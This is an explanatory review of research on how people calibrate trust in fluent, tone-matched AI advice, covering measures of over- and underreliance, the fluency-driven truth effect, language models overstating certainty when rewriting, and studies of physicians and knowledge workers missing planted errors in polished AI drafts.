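# How users calibrate trust in fluent, tone-matched AI advice on professional tasks

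## What does it mean to trust AI advice the right amount?

Language models such as ChatGPT now produce drafts, diagnoses and recommendations for people in many lines of work. Most of this advice is usable, but some is wrong, and the wrong advice often reads as smoothly as the rest. Users have to decide how much to rely on each piece of advice. Researchers treat this as a problem of calibration, meaning how closely a person's trust in advice, or use of it, follows how good the advice is.

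A manager at a consulting firm might ask a model to draft a proposal for a retailer with two warehouses. The manager pastes in a few earlier proposals and mentions that the team is free only from March. A minute later, the model returns a four-page draft. It is clear and grammatical, matches the manager's style down to the short paragraphs and dry opening, and starts the work plan in March. Its main recommendation is to close one warehouse, for a saving of $400,000 a year. But that figure leaves out the cost of trucking goods longer distances from the remaining warehouse, which would cancel most of the saving.

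The draft has four properties that can vary separately. Fluency is how smooth, well formed and easy to read a text is, whether or not it is accurate. Tone matching means adapting the AI's register, warmth or personality to the individual user, as with the borrowed style here. Tailoring means adapting the framing and emphasis of the advice to the user's circumstances and values, as with the March start. Correctness is whether the facts and reasoning hold, and in this draft they do not. The sum could have been right even in a clumsy text written in a stranger's style. Tailoring can improve advice as well as make it more agreeable, since a plan that starts when the team is free is a better plan. But the start date has no bearing on the trucking costs, so a manager who takes it as a sign of careful work still has no evidence that the arithmetic is right.

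Such drafts are now routine. Gallup's running tracker, *Artificial Intelligence*, shows that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. Daily use was higher in professional services (24%) and finance (29%). Writing and editing is the most common purpose, reported by 51% of those who use AI at work, according to Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, a Gallup article on the second quarter of 2026. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, published in November, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in mental effort. Use rises with education. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 45% of 20,275 US workers used AI for work at least monthly, as did 74% of those with a graduate degree, though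 the online sample was not random.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on autopilots and industrial control. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that studies of AI advice still draw on, opens with examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

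Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They treated reliance as a behaviour. Experiments on AI advice make the same distinction but define both terms more narrowly. Trust is the user's belief that the AI's advice is good, and researchers usually measure it with ratings, such as how reliable an assistant seems on a scale from 1 to 7. Reliance is what the user does with the advice, whether they accept it, edit it, reject it or change a decision.

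Later work has tended to adopt Lee and See's definition of calibration, a term older than their review, as the correspondence between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust, or undertrust in more recent writing. The corresponding terms for behaviour are overreliance, acting on advice more than its correctness warrants, and underreliance, not following advice that was right.

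A user judging a particular draft needs more than trust that is calibrated on average. Suppose a manager knows that 80% of a model's proposals are sound and gives each one 80% confidence. This manager is perfectly calibrated on average but can't tell which proposals are bad. The manager's trust lacks what Lee and See called resolution, meaning how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on decisions with AI support, similarly defines "appropriate reliance" as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference.

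### Why ratings and behaviour come apart

Trust ratings only loosely predict what people do. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, the correlation between participants' trust in the system and their tendency to follow its recommendation was 0.425, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the differences in following. Participants who trusted the system less made more use of the underlying evidence. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A sceptical user who checks a sound answer will end up accepting it, so a count of accepted answers cannot distinguish that user from one who accepted the answer on trust.

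Lee and See expected trust to match reliance only loosely. In their account, trust shapes a person's intention to rely on a system, but whether the person acts on that intention also depends on workload, lack of time, the effort of using the system, and their confidence in doing the job alone. A manager with an hour until the deadline may send an AI draft despite thinking poorly of it. Another may think well of the model but write the proposal without it, because explaining the client to it would take longer.

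Convenience can have the same effect. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted the competence of AI systems, citing shallow reasoning, weak mathematics and hallucinations (false statements that look plausible), but they still relied on AI heavily. The study attributes this to social barriers that students faced when asking a human expert for help but not when asking an AI.

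In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant. In one condition, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. Participants rated this assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet they came round to its answer on the final question 61% of the time. Each participant had been especially unsure about that question, so low self-confidence probably contributed.

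High ratings are no more reliable. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can express great trust in a system merely because it agrees with them, and researchers can't tell from that trust how they would handle the system's errors. Ratings are still the right way to learn whether a warm tone makes an adviser seem better, but researchers have to watch what people do to learn whether the manager would have sent the proposal.

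### Ten drafts

In a hypothetical case, the manager receives ten drafts over a few months, eight sound and two flawed, and accepts all ten. Overreliance is the share of flawed drafts that the manager accepts, here 2 out of 2, or 100%. Underreliance is the share of sound drafts that the manager rejects, here 0 out of 8, or 0%. Eight of the ten proposals that go out are sound, which looks respectable even though the manager caught neither flawed draft.

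A colleague who gets the same ten drafts accepts seven of the sound ones, and rejects the eighth along with both flawed ones. This colleague's overreliance is 0% and underreliance is 1 out of 8, or 12.5%. Discernment combines the two rates in a single number, the acceptance rate for correct advice minus the acceptance rate for wrong advice. The colleague scores 87.5 percentage points. The manager scores 100 − 100 = 0, and so would somebody who rejected every draft unread. (Signal detection theory has finer measures of the same skill.)

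A manager who accepts every draft has an overreliance rate of 100% even if only one draft in ten, or one in a thousand, is flawed, because the rate covers only cases where the advice is wrong. It doesn't measure how often the advice is wrong, which largely determines whether accepting everything is foolish.

Say that a proper check takes 20 minutes and always finds the flaw, and that a flaw which reaches the client costs five hours more to put right than one caught at the desk. Checking ten drafts takes 200 minutes. With two flawed drafts among them, the checks save 600 minutes; with one, they save 300, which is still worth the trouble. With one flawed draft in a hundred, the manager would spend 2,000 minutes on checks in order to save 300. In general a check pays for itself when

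*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the share of drafts with a flaw, *d* the share of flaws that a check catches, *L* the extra loss from a flaw that gets through and *c* the cost of the check. With these numbers the break-even point is 20/300, or about one flawed draft in fifteen. If the check finds only half the flaws, the point doubles to two in fifteen, and one flawed draft in ten no longer justifies it. If instead a flaw would cost fifty hours, a perfect check pays even at one flawed draft in a hundred.

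Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, build this logic into a benchmark that tests AI models, not people, on when to rely on a partner's work. Reliable work may still be worth checking if an error would be severe, but a check is worthless if no result could change the decision. In one of their scenarios, running a test adds 0.30 units of loss and lowers the expected later loss by only 0.046, so the right choice is to skip it. A manager who will send the proposal tonight whatever another reading finds has even less reason to check, because the reading cannot change the decision.

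Some users already take stakes into account. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, open questions about ChatGPT, and 11% described adjusting their trust to the situation. One respondent put it at 100% when a mistake would be acceptable and at 70–80% when the answer had to be right. Higher stakes justify more checking even though they don't make an answer less likely to be correct, so what this respondent called trust was a sensible policy for how much to rely on the answer.

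A global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, cited by Ryser and colleagues, found that 66% of employees rely on AI output without checking its accuracy. By the same reasoning, this widely repeated figure does not by itself establish overreliance. It is reasonable to send an unimportant email unchecked if the model that wrote it rarely gets such things wrong. It is more worrying that over half the employees surveyed reported mistakes at work that came from relying on AI too much.

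### The judge-advisor experiment

To find out whether advice changed a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. They usually run a judge-advisor experiment, in which the participant is the judge and makes the decision, and the advisor is, in these studies, an AI. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered before seeing the advice.

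*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the procedure. Participants read a profile of a person, choose one of two predictions about that person and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. They then see the AI's prediction with an explanation in ordinary language, and must pick out the features the AI highlighted to show that they have read it. Finally, they predict again and give a new confidence rating. Any change between the first and last answers is the combined effect of the advice and a second look at the problem.

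The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible outcomes. In four of them the first answer and the advice conflict:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
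| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

Researchers disagree about how to score cases in which a participant's first answer matches the AI's advice. If both are wrong and the participant keeps the answer, the older method counts this as overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues introduced a newer method in 2023 that excludes such cases, on the grounds that nobody can tell whether the participant relied on the AI or simply shared its mistake. Ten of the studies in the review use the older method and ten use the newer one, so overreliance rates from two papers may not be comparable. The ten-draft example follows the older method because the manager never gave a first answer.

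When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how much advice changed it. The weight of advice is the change from the first estimate to the final one, divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice. Somebody who forecasts 100, receives advice of 150 and settles on 120 has moved 20 of a possible 50, a weight of 0.4. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the average weight was 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. The weight measures only influence, so whether 0.4 is too high or too low depends on how accurate the advice was.

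The design fits the manager's situation imperfectly. People ask for a draft to avoid writing one, so there is no first answer to compare with the final one. Committing to an answer first may also make participants more critical of the advice than they would be at work. Four of the reviewed studies showed the advice from the start in at least some of their experiments, so those experiments could not use measures that depend on people changing their minds. The results are also harder to apply to professional work because the participants in 20 of the 22 studies were lay people or crowd workers, and 45% of the studies set tasks that were not relevant to their participants' expertise.

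## Does fluent wording make wrong answers more believable?

Readers who cannot check a claim directly have to judge it by other signs, such as how easily it reads. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency, the feeling that information takes little effort to perceive and understand. This feeling is the reader's reaction, so it differs slightly from the fluency of the text itself. Smooth, grammatical prose usually produces it, but so do a clear typeface, a familiar name or a sentence the reader has seen before.

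People tend to rate a statement as truer when it is easier to take in, either because they have seen it before or because the print stands out clearly from the page. This is called the truth effect, or illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that people mistake ease for familiarity and treat familiarity as a sign of truth. The effect is generally modest, and knowing the subject does not reliably prevent it.

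Trusting fluent writing is a reasonable rule of thumb, because a clear account of a technical matter often comes from somebody who understands it. People who don't understand it tend to write vaguely. Language models weaken that link. In the essay *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, Vidotto (2026) argues that their training favours plausible language over truth, so they write convincingly even when their information is incomplete or false. Vidotto thinks such text exploits weaknesses in readers, including the truth effect.

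Readers also judge advice by their assumptions about its source. The machine heuristic is a set of ready-made beliefs about anything a machine produces. Some are favourable, such as the belief that computers are more objective and accurate than people. The negative machine heuristic is the belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A conversational tone like a colleague's might weaken the unfavourable belief and leave the favourable one intact.

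### A fluent falsehood against a curt truth

Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands found that users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, the university's overview of its research.

A tie between these two systems does not mean that readers ignored the facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers gave a curt, false chatbot 3 out of 7, and that fluent wording and correct content each added one point:

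| | False content | Correct content |
|---|---|---|
| Curt wording | 3 | 4 |
| Fluent wording | 4 | 5 |

The fluent falsehood and the curt truth tie at 4, although readers mark down false content in both styles. If the two effects simply add up, a tie means that good wording earned as much credit as being right. (The two systems would also tie if neither quality mattered, but the university credits the false chatbot's standing to its fluent language.)

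In this example, readers rate correct answers one point higher than wrong ones in both styles. A user who accepts any answer rated 4 or higher would accept only correct answers from a curt chatbot, but both correct and wrong answers from a fluent one. Requiring a 5 from a fluent chatbot would solve the problem, if the user realised that fluent answers needed a higher threshold. Language models nearly always write fluently, so users are usually comparing one fluent answer with another (the bottom row), and the smooth wording doesn't help them tell good answers from bad.

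Readers can penalize a false answer only if they know enough to doubt it. People reviewing work in their own profession may know more than the average chatbot user and have more reason to look for mistakes. Experiments with polished workplace drafts test whether these reviewers find the mistakes.

### Conversational chatbots and false health claims

Participants in Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* found an AI health assistant more credible when it was highly conversational, even when its information was blatantly wrong, according to the Penn State news article *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). All 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new assistant. Each chose a prompt from a prepared pool, received false health information and rated its credibility. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than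 chemotherapy in treating cancer. The researchers varied how conversational the assistant was.

Liao and Sundar explain this through the negative machine heuristic. They propose that people trust a conversational assistant more because it is less likely to remind them of a mechanical device that lacks judgement. The effect of conversational manner on trust is well supported, because the researchers controlled which version each person saw. Their explanation is less certain, because they did not control what people assumed about machines. Something else about the conversational version could have both raised trust and weakened those assumptions.

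The study did not examine professional work, but if the explanation is right, conversational manner should matter most there for advice that seems to call for human judgement, such as how to handle a difficult client, and less for a calculation of freight costs, where people may be happy with a mechanical adviser.

The same experiment tested four arrangements for checking the answer. One group had no verification option, and another saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A third had to click a verification button before proceeding, and for a fourth the button was optional. Each arrangement was tested with both conversational styles, making eight groups of about 60 people each.

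Nearly half of the participants who had the option to check the information did so. The warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among participants who clicked a button. In the voluntary group, this may partly be because people with doubts are more likely to check. The compulsory button gives better evidence of the effect of checking because participants had no choice. But the experiment included no true answers, so it cannot show whether checking makes people better at telling true from false or just more suspicious of everything.

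In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied people searching for information with a chatbot while fact-checking tools were available. Warmth made participants more likely to agree with the chatbot's incorrect answers. This result adds to Liao and Sundar's credibility ratings because it concerns reliance as well as belief. Some participants always checked and others never did, and the decision depended mainly on characteristics of the user. This suggests that offering a check mostly helps people who were already inclined to use one.

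### Does sounding certain matter?

One experiment appears to point the other way. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, to judge 15 chatbot replies to common health questions. The topics were chest pain, rashes, headaches with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child with a high fever. The researchers themselves rated ten replies as accurate and five as inaccurate. Eight replies were worded confidently and seven tentatively. Seven of the 15 included a disclaimer.

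Participants trusted inaccurate advice much less than accurate advice, by about two points on a seven-point scale. Across all replies, they agreed that the advice was accurate in 75% of judgements of accurate replies and 23% of judgements of inaccurate ones. That gap of about 53 percentage points is a form of discernment, though it measures what people believed and not what they did. They did worst on an inaccurate reply about the headache with disturbed vision, which 36% thought was accurate.

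Wording made little difference, even to how confident the chatbot seemed. Averaging the scores that Denecke and Gabarron give for each reply, on scales where 7 is the strongest agreement, produces this pattern:

| Reply | "The chatbot sounds confident" | "I would follow the advice" |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, confident wording | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Accurate, tentative wording | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Inaccurate, confident wording | 4.0 | 2.6 |
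| Inaccurate, tentative wording | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Participants thought the chatbot sounded more confident when it was right, however the reply was worded. They were also more willing to follow inaccurate advice when it was tentative, but this second finding comes from only five replies, which differed in more than tone. In one confident reply, the chatbot said heartburn is never dangerous and advised the user to ignore it. In one tentative reply, it said a headache with disturbed vision was probably due to eye strain or dehydration, and suggested rest and water. The tentative reply makes a more ordinary mistake, which a reader could easily take for common sense.

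The study is weak evidence that tone doesn't matter. The researchers did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, showed everyone the replies in the same order, and did not check beforehand that readers could tell the two tones apart. Readers may not notice a single "probably". Some participants did write that words like "probably" and "maybe" reduced their confidence, although language models sorted those comments into themes without human supervision.

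Disclaimers had no consistent effect either. The share of participants who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% across replies with a disclaimer, and from 41% to 89% across those without one. The disclaimers' wording varied too much for a clean test. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues ran a more direct test in *AI talking science*, in which 508 people read a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain training data had no significant effect on trust.

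A null result for stated certainty here wouldn't contradict the Radboud result or Liao and Sundar's, because Radboud's researchers varied fluency and Liao and Sundar varied conversational manner. The claim in the consulting manager's draft shows how the three differ. "Close one warehouse. Saves $400,000." is curt and certain. "Closing one of the two warehouses would save about $400,000 a year" is more fluent and just as certain. Adding "probably" before "save" makes that sentence less certain but no less fluent. A friendly opening that thanks the manager for the background on the client would make any of these versions more conversational without changing the claim.

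Sounding certain may still affect how much users trust a chatbot. Aalborg University describes a student thesis in which a chatbot gave confident or uncertain answers and called itself either "I" or "the system". Confident answers raised trust, especially in the chatbot's competence, and participants more often chose the confident chatbot as their main information source. Some became sceptical when it seemed too sure of itself and couldn't support what it said. The thesis had only 24 participants, so it is weak evidence on its own, but a larger set of experiments also found that certainty matters.

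### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared how likely a model's answers were to be right with how likely people thought they were. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer, then had it write an explanation. Participants read the question and the explanation, without seeing the model's probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. In an illustrative example, the model assigns its answer a probability of 0.46 and the reader estimates 0.95.

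Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. They also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own probabilities did. The researchers call this second shortfall the discrimination gap, and it corresponds to what Lee and See called resolution.

Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions to cover the models' full range of confidence, including many on which the models had low confidence. As a result, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 got only 55% and 50% of the multiple-choice questions right, and GPT-4o got 63% of the trivia questions right. A participant who expected a chatbot to do as well as it does on everyday questions would have overestimated its accuracy. Current models are far more accurate, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about today's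 users.

The second experiment doesn't have this weakness because it compared different explanations of the same answers. The researchers prompted the models to write nine kinds of explanation, combining three levels of certainty with three lengths, and showed them to 179 people. The certainty language came at the start of each explanation. Both certainty and length affected how much participants believed the answer. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy.

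Length could not have been a sign of careful work here, because the model chose its answer before it wrote the explanation. A reader may still treat it as one. When a person can give several reasons for an answer, that is some evidence that they thought about it, but a language model can give reasons for a wrong answer just as easily as for a right one. Reasoning that a model does before it answers is different, since it can improve the answer. A manager who asks a model to justify the warehouse recommendation and gets two pages back learns very little from the second page unless it contains something the manager can check, such as the trucking costs.

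The effect of certainty is harder to reconcile with Denecke and Gabarron's finding. The difference is likely due in part to the strength of the wording and in part to the reader's knowledge. Most people have some idea of what to do about heartburn or a feverish child. Steyvers and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on which people without special training score little better than chance, so most of their participants had little to rely on except the explanation. Wording may matter more when a reader can't judge the content. If so, it would have little influence on a tax adviser reading about tax, but more when the same model summarises an engineering report for them. No experiment described here varied expertise and wording together, so this remains a guess.

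In the same experiments, when the certainty of the wording matched the model's internal confidence, the overestimation shrank and participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So readers can make good use of hedges if the hedges reflect a real chance of error and are still in the text when they read it.

### Doubt lost in rewriting

People often ask language models to tidy, shorten or simplify other people's carefully written text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether the models preserve the uncertainty in the original. One radiology report in their data listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one of several possible explanations for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. When the model Qwen3 paraphrased the report, it presented the disease as the explanation. A clinician who relied on the paraphrase might start treating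 a condition that the radiologist had only suggested.

The researchers call such a change certainty distortion. If *c* is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the change in a rewrite is

*δ* = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(original).

The distortion rate is the share of rewrites that raised or lowered certainty, meaning *δ* is not zero. Because *c* can't be measured directly, the researchers had another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge which text in each pair expressed more certainty. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, with neither text labeled as the original.

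Human readers agreed only weakly on such comparisons, scoring about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judging model's judgments correlated somewhat better with the human consensus (0.47) than the average individual's did (0.34). The rates are therefore a fair guide to what readers in general would perceive, but they include slight shifts that many individual readers would miss.

In the main test, five models rewrote single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Their distortion rates were:

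| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. However, Llama lowered it more often on radiology, and both Llama and GPT-5.4 nano raised and lowered it about equally often on science. On the science tasks, every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50–75% of the least certain original sentences but weakened only 20–50% of the most certain ones.

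News style explains some of this. Claude and Gemini tended to write like science journalists, using phrases such as "Researchers have" and verbs such as "discovered", and the hedges disappeared. Journalists do this too, but by the same measure, only 23.9% of the news sentences that people had written about these findings differed in certainty from the originals. The comparison is loose because the journalists were not doing the same task as the models. News style also cannot explain the changes in the plain paraphrases, which were not meant to read like news.

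Repeated editing can add to the problem. When the researchers had each model paraphrase its own output five times, most of the distortion in the science sentences appeared in the first round, but certainty in the radiology sentences kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised it in 20% of cases after one round and in 40% after five. A professional document that AI edits several times might change in the same way, though the researchers tested only science and medicine.

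Larger models did not remove the distortion. On news rewriting, the distortion rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.4's rate was 46.1%, slightly higher than its smallest version's. Rates were lower for whole documents, with changes in 15–25% of the claims from academic abstracts. The changes there were more lopsided, with 3 to 11 increases for every decrease. The researchers have not validated the document measure against human readers as thoroughly as the sentence measure.

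Belem and colleagues tested whether instructions could stop a model from changing the certainty of a text when rewriting it. They added instructions to preserve the meaning, to avoid unsupported content and finally to preserve certainty. Together, these cut the average share of rewrites that expressed the wrong degree of certainty from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The last instruction also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common.

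Asking a chatbot to be accurate may make its summaries less accurate. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes a study in which Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee analysed almost 5,000 summaries of scientific work by ten models and found inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases. The models were five times more likely than human experts to overgeneralise, and prompting for accuracy made this more common, according to Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*. Overgeneralising means stretching the scope of a finding, for instance from the patients in a trial to patients everywhere. Like overstating a finding's certainty, it makes a result sound more settled than it is.

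Belem and colleagues measured texts and did not test how readers responded to them. Denecke and Gabarron's results suggest that many readers would hardly notice the change in tone when a "may" disappears. They would still be misled, because the hedge was part of the claim. A colleague who receives only the paraphrase would not know that it left out other possible diagnoses, which the radiologist who asked for it could find by checking the original.

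## Do professionals catch the errors in polished AI drafts?

Professionals who review an AI draft in their own field usually know enough to find its mistakes, and they often have to answer for any they miss. Researchers can test whether that is enough by planting an error in a draft. Because they know what the error is, they can measure overreliance by checking whether it remains in the version the reviewer sends out, without asking reviewers how much they trust the AI.

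### Physicians and planted errors

More than 100 health systems use AI to help clinicians answer messages that patients send through online portals. Biro and colleagues tested this use in a simulation for *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They asked 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One had a typo in the name of a medication, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

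Each of the four errors was missed by at least 65% of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Five flagged the ketoacidosis. Between 35% and 45% sent each flawed draft unedited. So for each flawed draft, at least a fifth of the physicians edited the text but left the error in. A clinic therefore can't treat edits to a reply as proof that someone checked its medical content.

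In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use, although four of the 18 drafts were not.

A check this weak is worthwhile less often. In the consulting example, a check that found only a quarter of the flaws would be worthwhile only if at least four drafts in fifteen were flawed, rather than one in fifteen. Missing a ketoacidosis can kill a child, so even a weak check of such a message is worth the time. But at these rates, a clinic with no other safeguard would let most such errors through.

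Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Medical Economics lists other possible causes, including fatigue and a tendency to stop looking for other diagnoses once the AI has offered a plausible one. The experiment can't separate these causes or show that smooth writing played any part. It had no comparison group that read clumsier drafts or answered the patients unaided. Some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis even when writing their own reply.

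The physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each, according to Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, argues that omissions in clinical notes should be harder to find than false statements, because there are no wrong words to notice. Biro's study planted only four errors, too few to settle whether omissions are harder to find.

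Professionals do much better on some other tasks. Fox and colleagues collected several published detection rates. In one study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists found an average of 61.8% of missing words, with individual scores from 42% to 92%. *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition errors often produce a word that looks out of place, and the doctor may remember what was said. But the stomach-bug reply was a plausible answer to a parent's question, so the physician had to make a diagnosis independently of the draft to see that it was wrong.

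### A polished proposal

To test whether polish itself hides flaws, researchers have to vary the polish and keep the flaws the same. The workplace software company Atlassian did this with a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two basic flaws. It recommended building a self-help site without a plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site rather than by the reduction in requests.

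Atlassian randomly assigned 903 knowledge workers to one of three versions of a draft. The first was unpolished. In the second, AI had corrected the grammar, added formatting and replaced plain words with business language. The third was the polished version with the line "Status: Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback. All three versions had the same flaws, whereas the Radboud experiment compared a fluent false statement with a curt true one.

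Reviewers of the polished, unlabelled version were 22% less likely to flag the missing adoption plan and 15% less likely to catch the bad measure of success. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback. They were 1.7 times as likely to agree that the author had put in a lot of effort, and 2.5 times as likely to consider the draft highly finalised.

The first two figures are relative changes, and Atlassian does not publish the rates behind them. If half the reviewers of the rough version noticed the missing plan, a 22% drop would mean that 39% noticed it in the polished version. If only a tenth noticed it in the rough version, the figure would fall to about 8%. In both cases, polish prevented roughly one detection in five, a real but moderate loss. An effect of that size wouldn't account for most of what Biro's physicians missed. If polish had reduced their detection of the ketoacidosis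 by the same proportion, about 32% of them would have caught it in a rough draft, compared with the 25% who caught it in the draft they saw.

The polished version was also harder to read. Reviewers spent 62% more time on it and read it 31% more slowly, which suggests that the text was at least a tenth longer. Processing fluency doesn't easily explain this result, since reviewers missed more in the text that took more effort to read. Business vocabulary and extra length may have hidden the gaps. Reviewers may also have assumed that someone had already checked a document that looked finished. The results for the labelled version fit this second explanation better, since its wording was the same.

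When the draft carried an early-draft label and a request for feedback, the share of reviewers who thought it was highly finalised fell from 37% to 21%, and their willingness to criticise returned to the level of the unpolished version. The author lost no credit, and the share who saw high effort rose slightly, from 64% to 69%. Atlassian concludes that an early-draft label almost entirely removes the effect of polish, but it gives no flaw-detection rate for the labelled version, so the published results don't show whether reviewers also found more flaws. The request for feedback may also have had more effect than the label, since the experiment didn't test them separately.

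The reviewers in this experiment were judging a document from a colleague, so they are more like the partner who receives the proposal from the manager than the manager who asked the model for it. The partner sees a finished-looking document and may not know how little time anyone has spent on it, which a label from the manager would at least reveal.

Managers and people aged 46 or over found the flaws about equally often in the polished and unpolished versions, while entry-level employees and those under 30 found them much less often in the polished one. Atlassian attributes this to experience, which is plausible for these particular flaws because managers routinely ask how staff will adopt a new system and how anyone will know it has worked. But age and seniority tend to go together, and Atlassian did not assign them, so the comparison can't show whether age, seniority or something else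 made the difference. The physicians in Biro's study were all in practice and still missed errors.

Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury (2026), in *Eclipsing Expertise*, designed an experiment that combines the strengths of these two studies. Experts receive advice from an AI decision-support system that varies in eloquence but always contains the same analysis, including a planted logical error. The researchers suspect that eloquent advice leads experts to judge quickly and check less, especially when it sounds the way they expect good analysis to sound. They presented the work as emerging research and reported expected contributions but no results, so it is not yet evidence that eloquence misleads experts.

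Another gap in the design is that every expert sees a flawed analysis, so more detections in the plain version could mean either that experts read it more carefully or that they are harder on plain writing. Adding a sound analysis in both styles would show which, because experts who were only harder on plain writing would also reject the sound analysis more often in its plain version.

### Why clinicians leave most drafts unused

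Reports from clinics look very different from Biro's simulation. In *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe several deployments in which clinicians could use an AI draft or ignore it. In one, clinicians used 12% of 21,323 drafts. In another, they used an average of 20%. In a third, they used 17.5%, rising to 35.8% in a later period when nurses had joined. Clinicians in that deployment used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that adoption was low in live pilots and that drafts almost always needed edits before sending.

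Part of the difference comes from the task, because the simulation asked physicians to deal with every draft, whereas a clinician at work can ignore the draft and write a short reply. These clinicians were clearly not sending whatever the AI wrote.

Clinicians used AI drafts that had fewer errors, on average, than the ones they discarded. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, examined 1,570 drafts from Stanford Health Care. The 132 drafts that clinicians used contained 36 errors (0.27 per draft), while the 1,438 they discarded contained 989 (0.69 per draft). The used drafts were less likely to leave part of the patient's question unanswered, include another patient's data or greet the patient by the wrong name.

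Some subtler types of error were slightly more common in the drafts clinicians used, including failing to say that a patient needed more urgent care, leaving out advice on which symptoms to watch for, and not considering another diagnosis. Chen and colleagues had expected this pattern, predicting that obvious flaws would deter clinicians from using a draft while mistakes in clinical reasoning would go unnoticed. But each increase was about one percentage point or less, and because the used drafts contained only 36 errors, one or two errors could account for it.

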